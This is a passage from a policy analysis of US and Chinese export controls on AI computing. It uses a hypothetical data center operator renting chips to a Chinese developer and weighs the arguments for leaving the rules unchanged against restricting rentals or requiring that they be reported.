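Selat could therefore, in principle, face penalties in China if it turns Lantern away to comply with BIS. This risk matters mainly to operators with Chinese shareholders or offices in China. China is not publicly known to have punished a data center operator on these grounds.

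Beijing's draft export controls do not cover remote use of Chinese models, much as BIS's controls did not cover rented chips before November. Beijing can therefore argue that Washington has abandoned a distinction both governments used to accept.

### Leaving the rules as they are

A government could also decide that the existing rules are enough. The best argument for this is that renting chips to Chinese companies gives the United States more control than selling chips to them. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. A cloud provider can see how much computing a tenant uses and can cut off access at any time.

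Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the related argument that selling the company's chips in China would help keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Nvidia would profit from those sales, but Egan and Heim, who do not share that interest, similarly argue that developers who use American computing come to rely on American software and have less reason to write their own.

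Control over a rented chip is of limited use, though. If Selat cut Lantern off on day 30 of a 36-day run, Lantern could take its latest saved copy of the model and finish the last six days elsewhere. And Selat can see how much computing Lantern uses, but Washington can't unless somebody has to report it, which is the argument for reporting conditions.

Dependence is also hard to maintain when the other side is trying to end it. In 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to buy.

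The amount of computing involved is the main argument against doing nothing. IAPS calculates that if China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, its access to advanced AI computing rises by about 60%. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing is 23% of China's total, which implies an increase of only about 30%. On either estimate, rented chips make a large difference to what Chinese developers can train. The 670,000 H100s in IAPS's calculation could support more than 80 simultaneous runs like Lantern's original one, each on 8,000 H100s.

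Restricting that computing and requiring reports about it are separate decisions. A government persuaded by Egan and Heim's argument about control could let Selat rent to Lantern and still require Selat to report the run. Lantern would then have less reason to move to Huawei's chips than if it lost the cluster.
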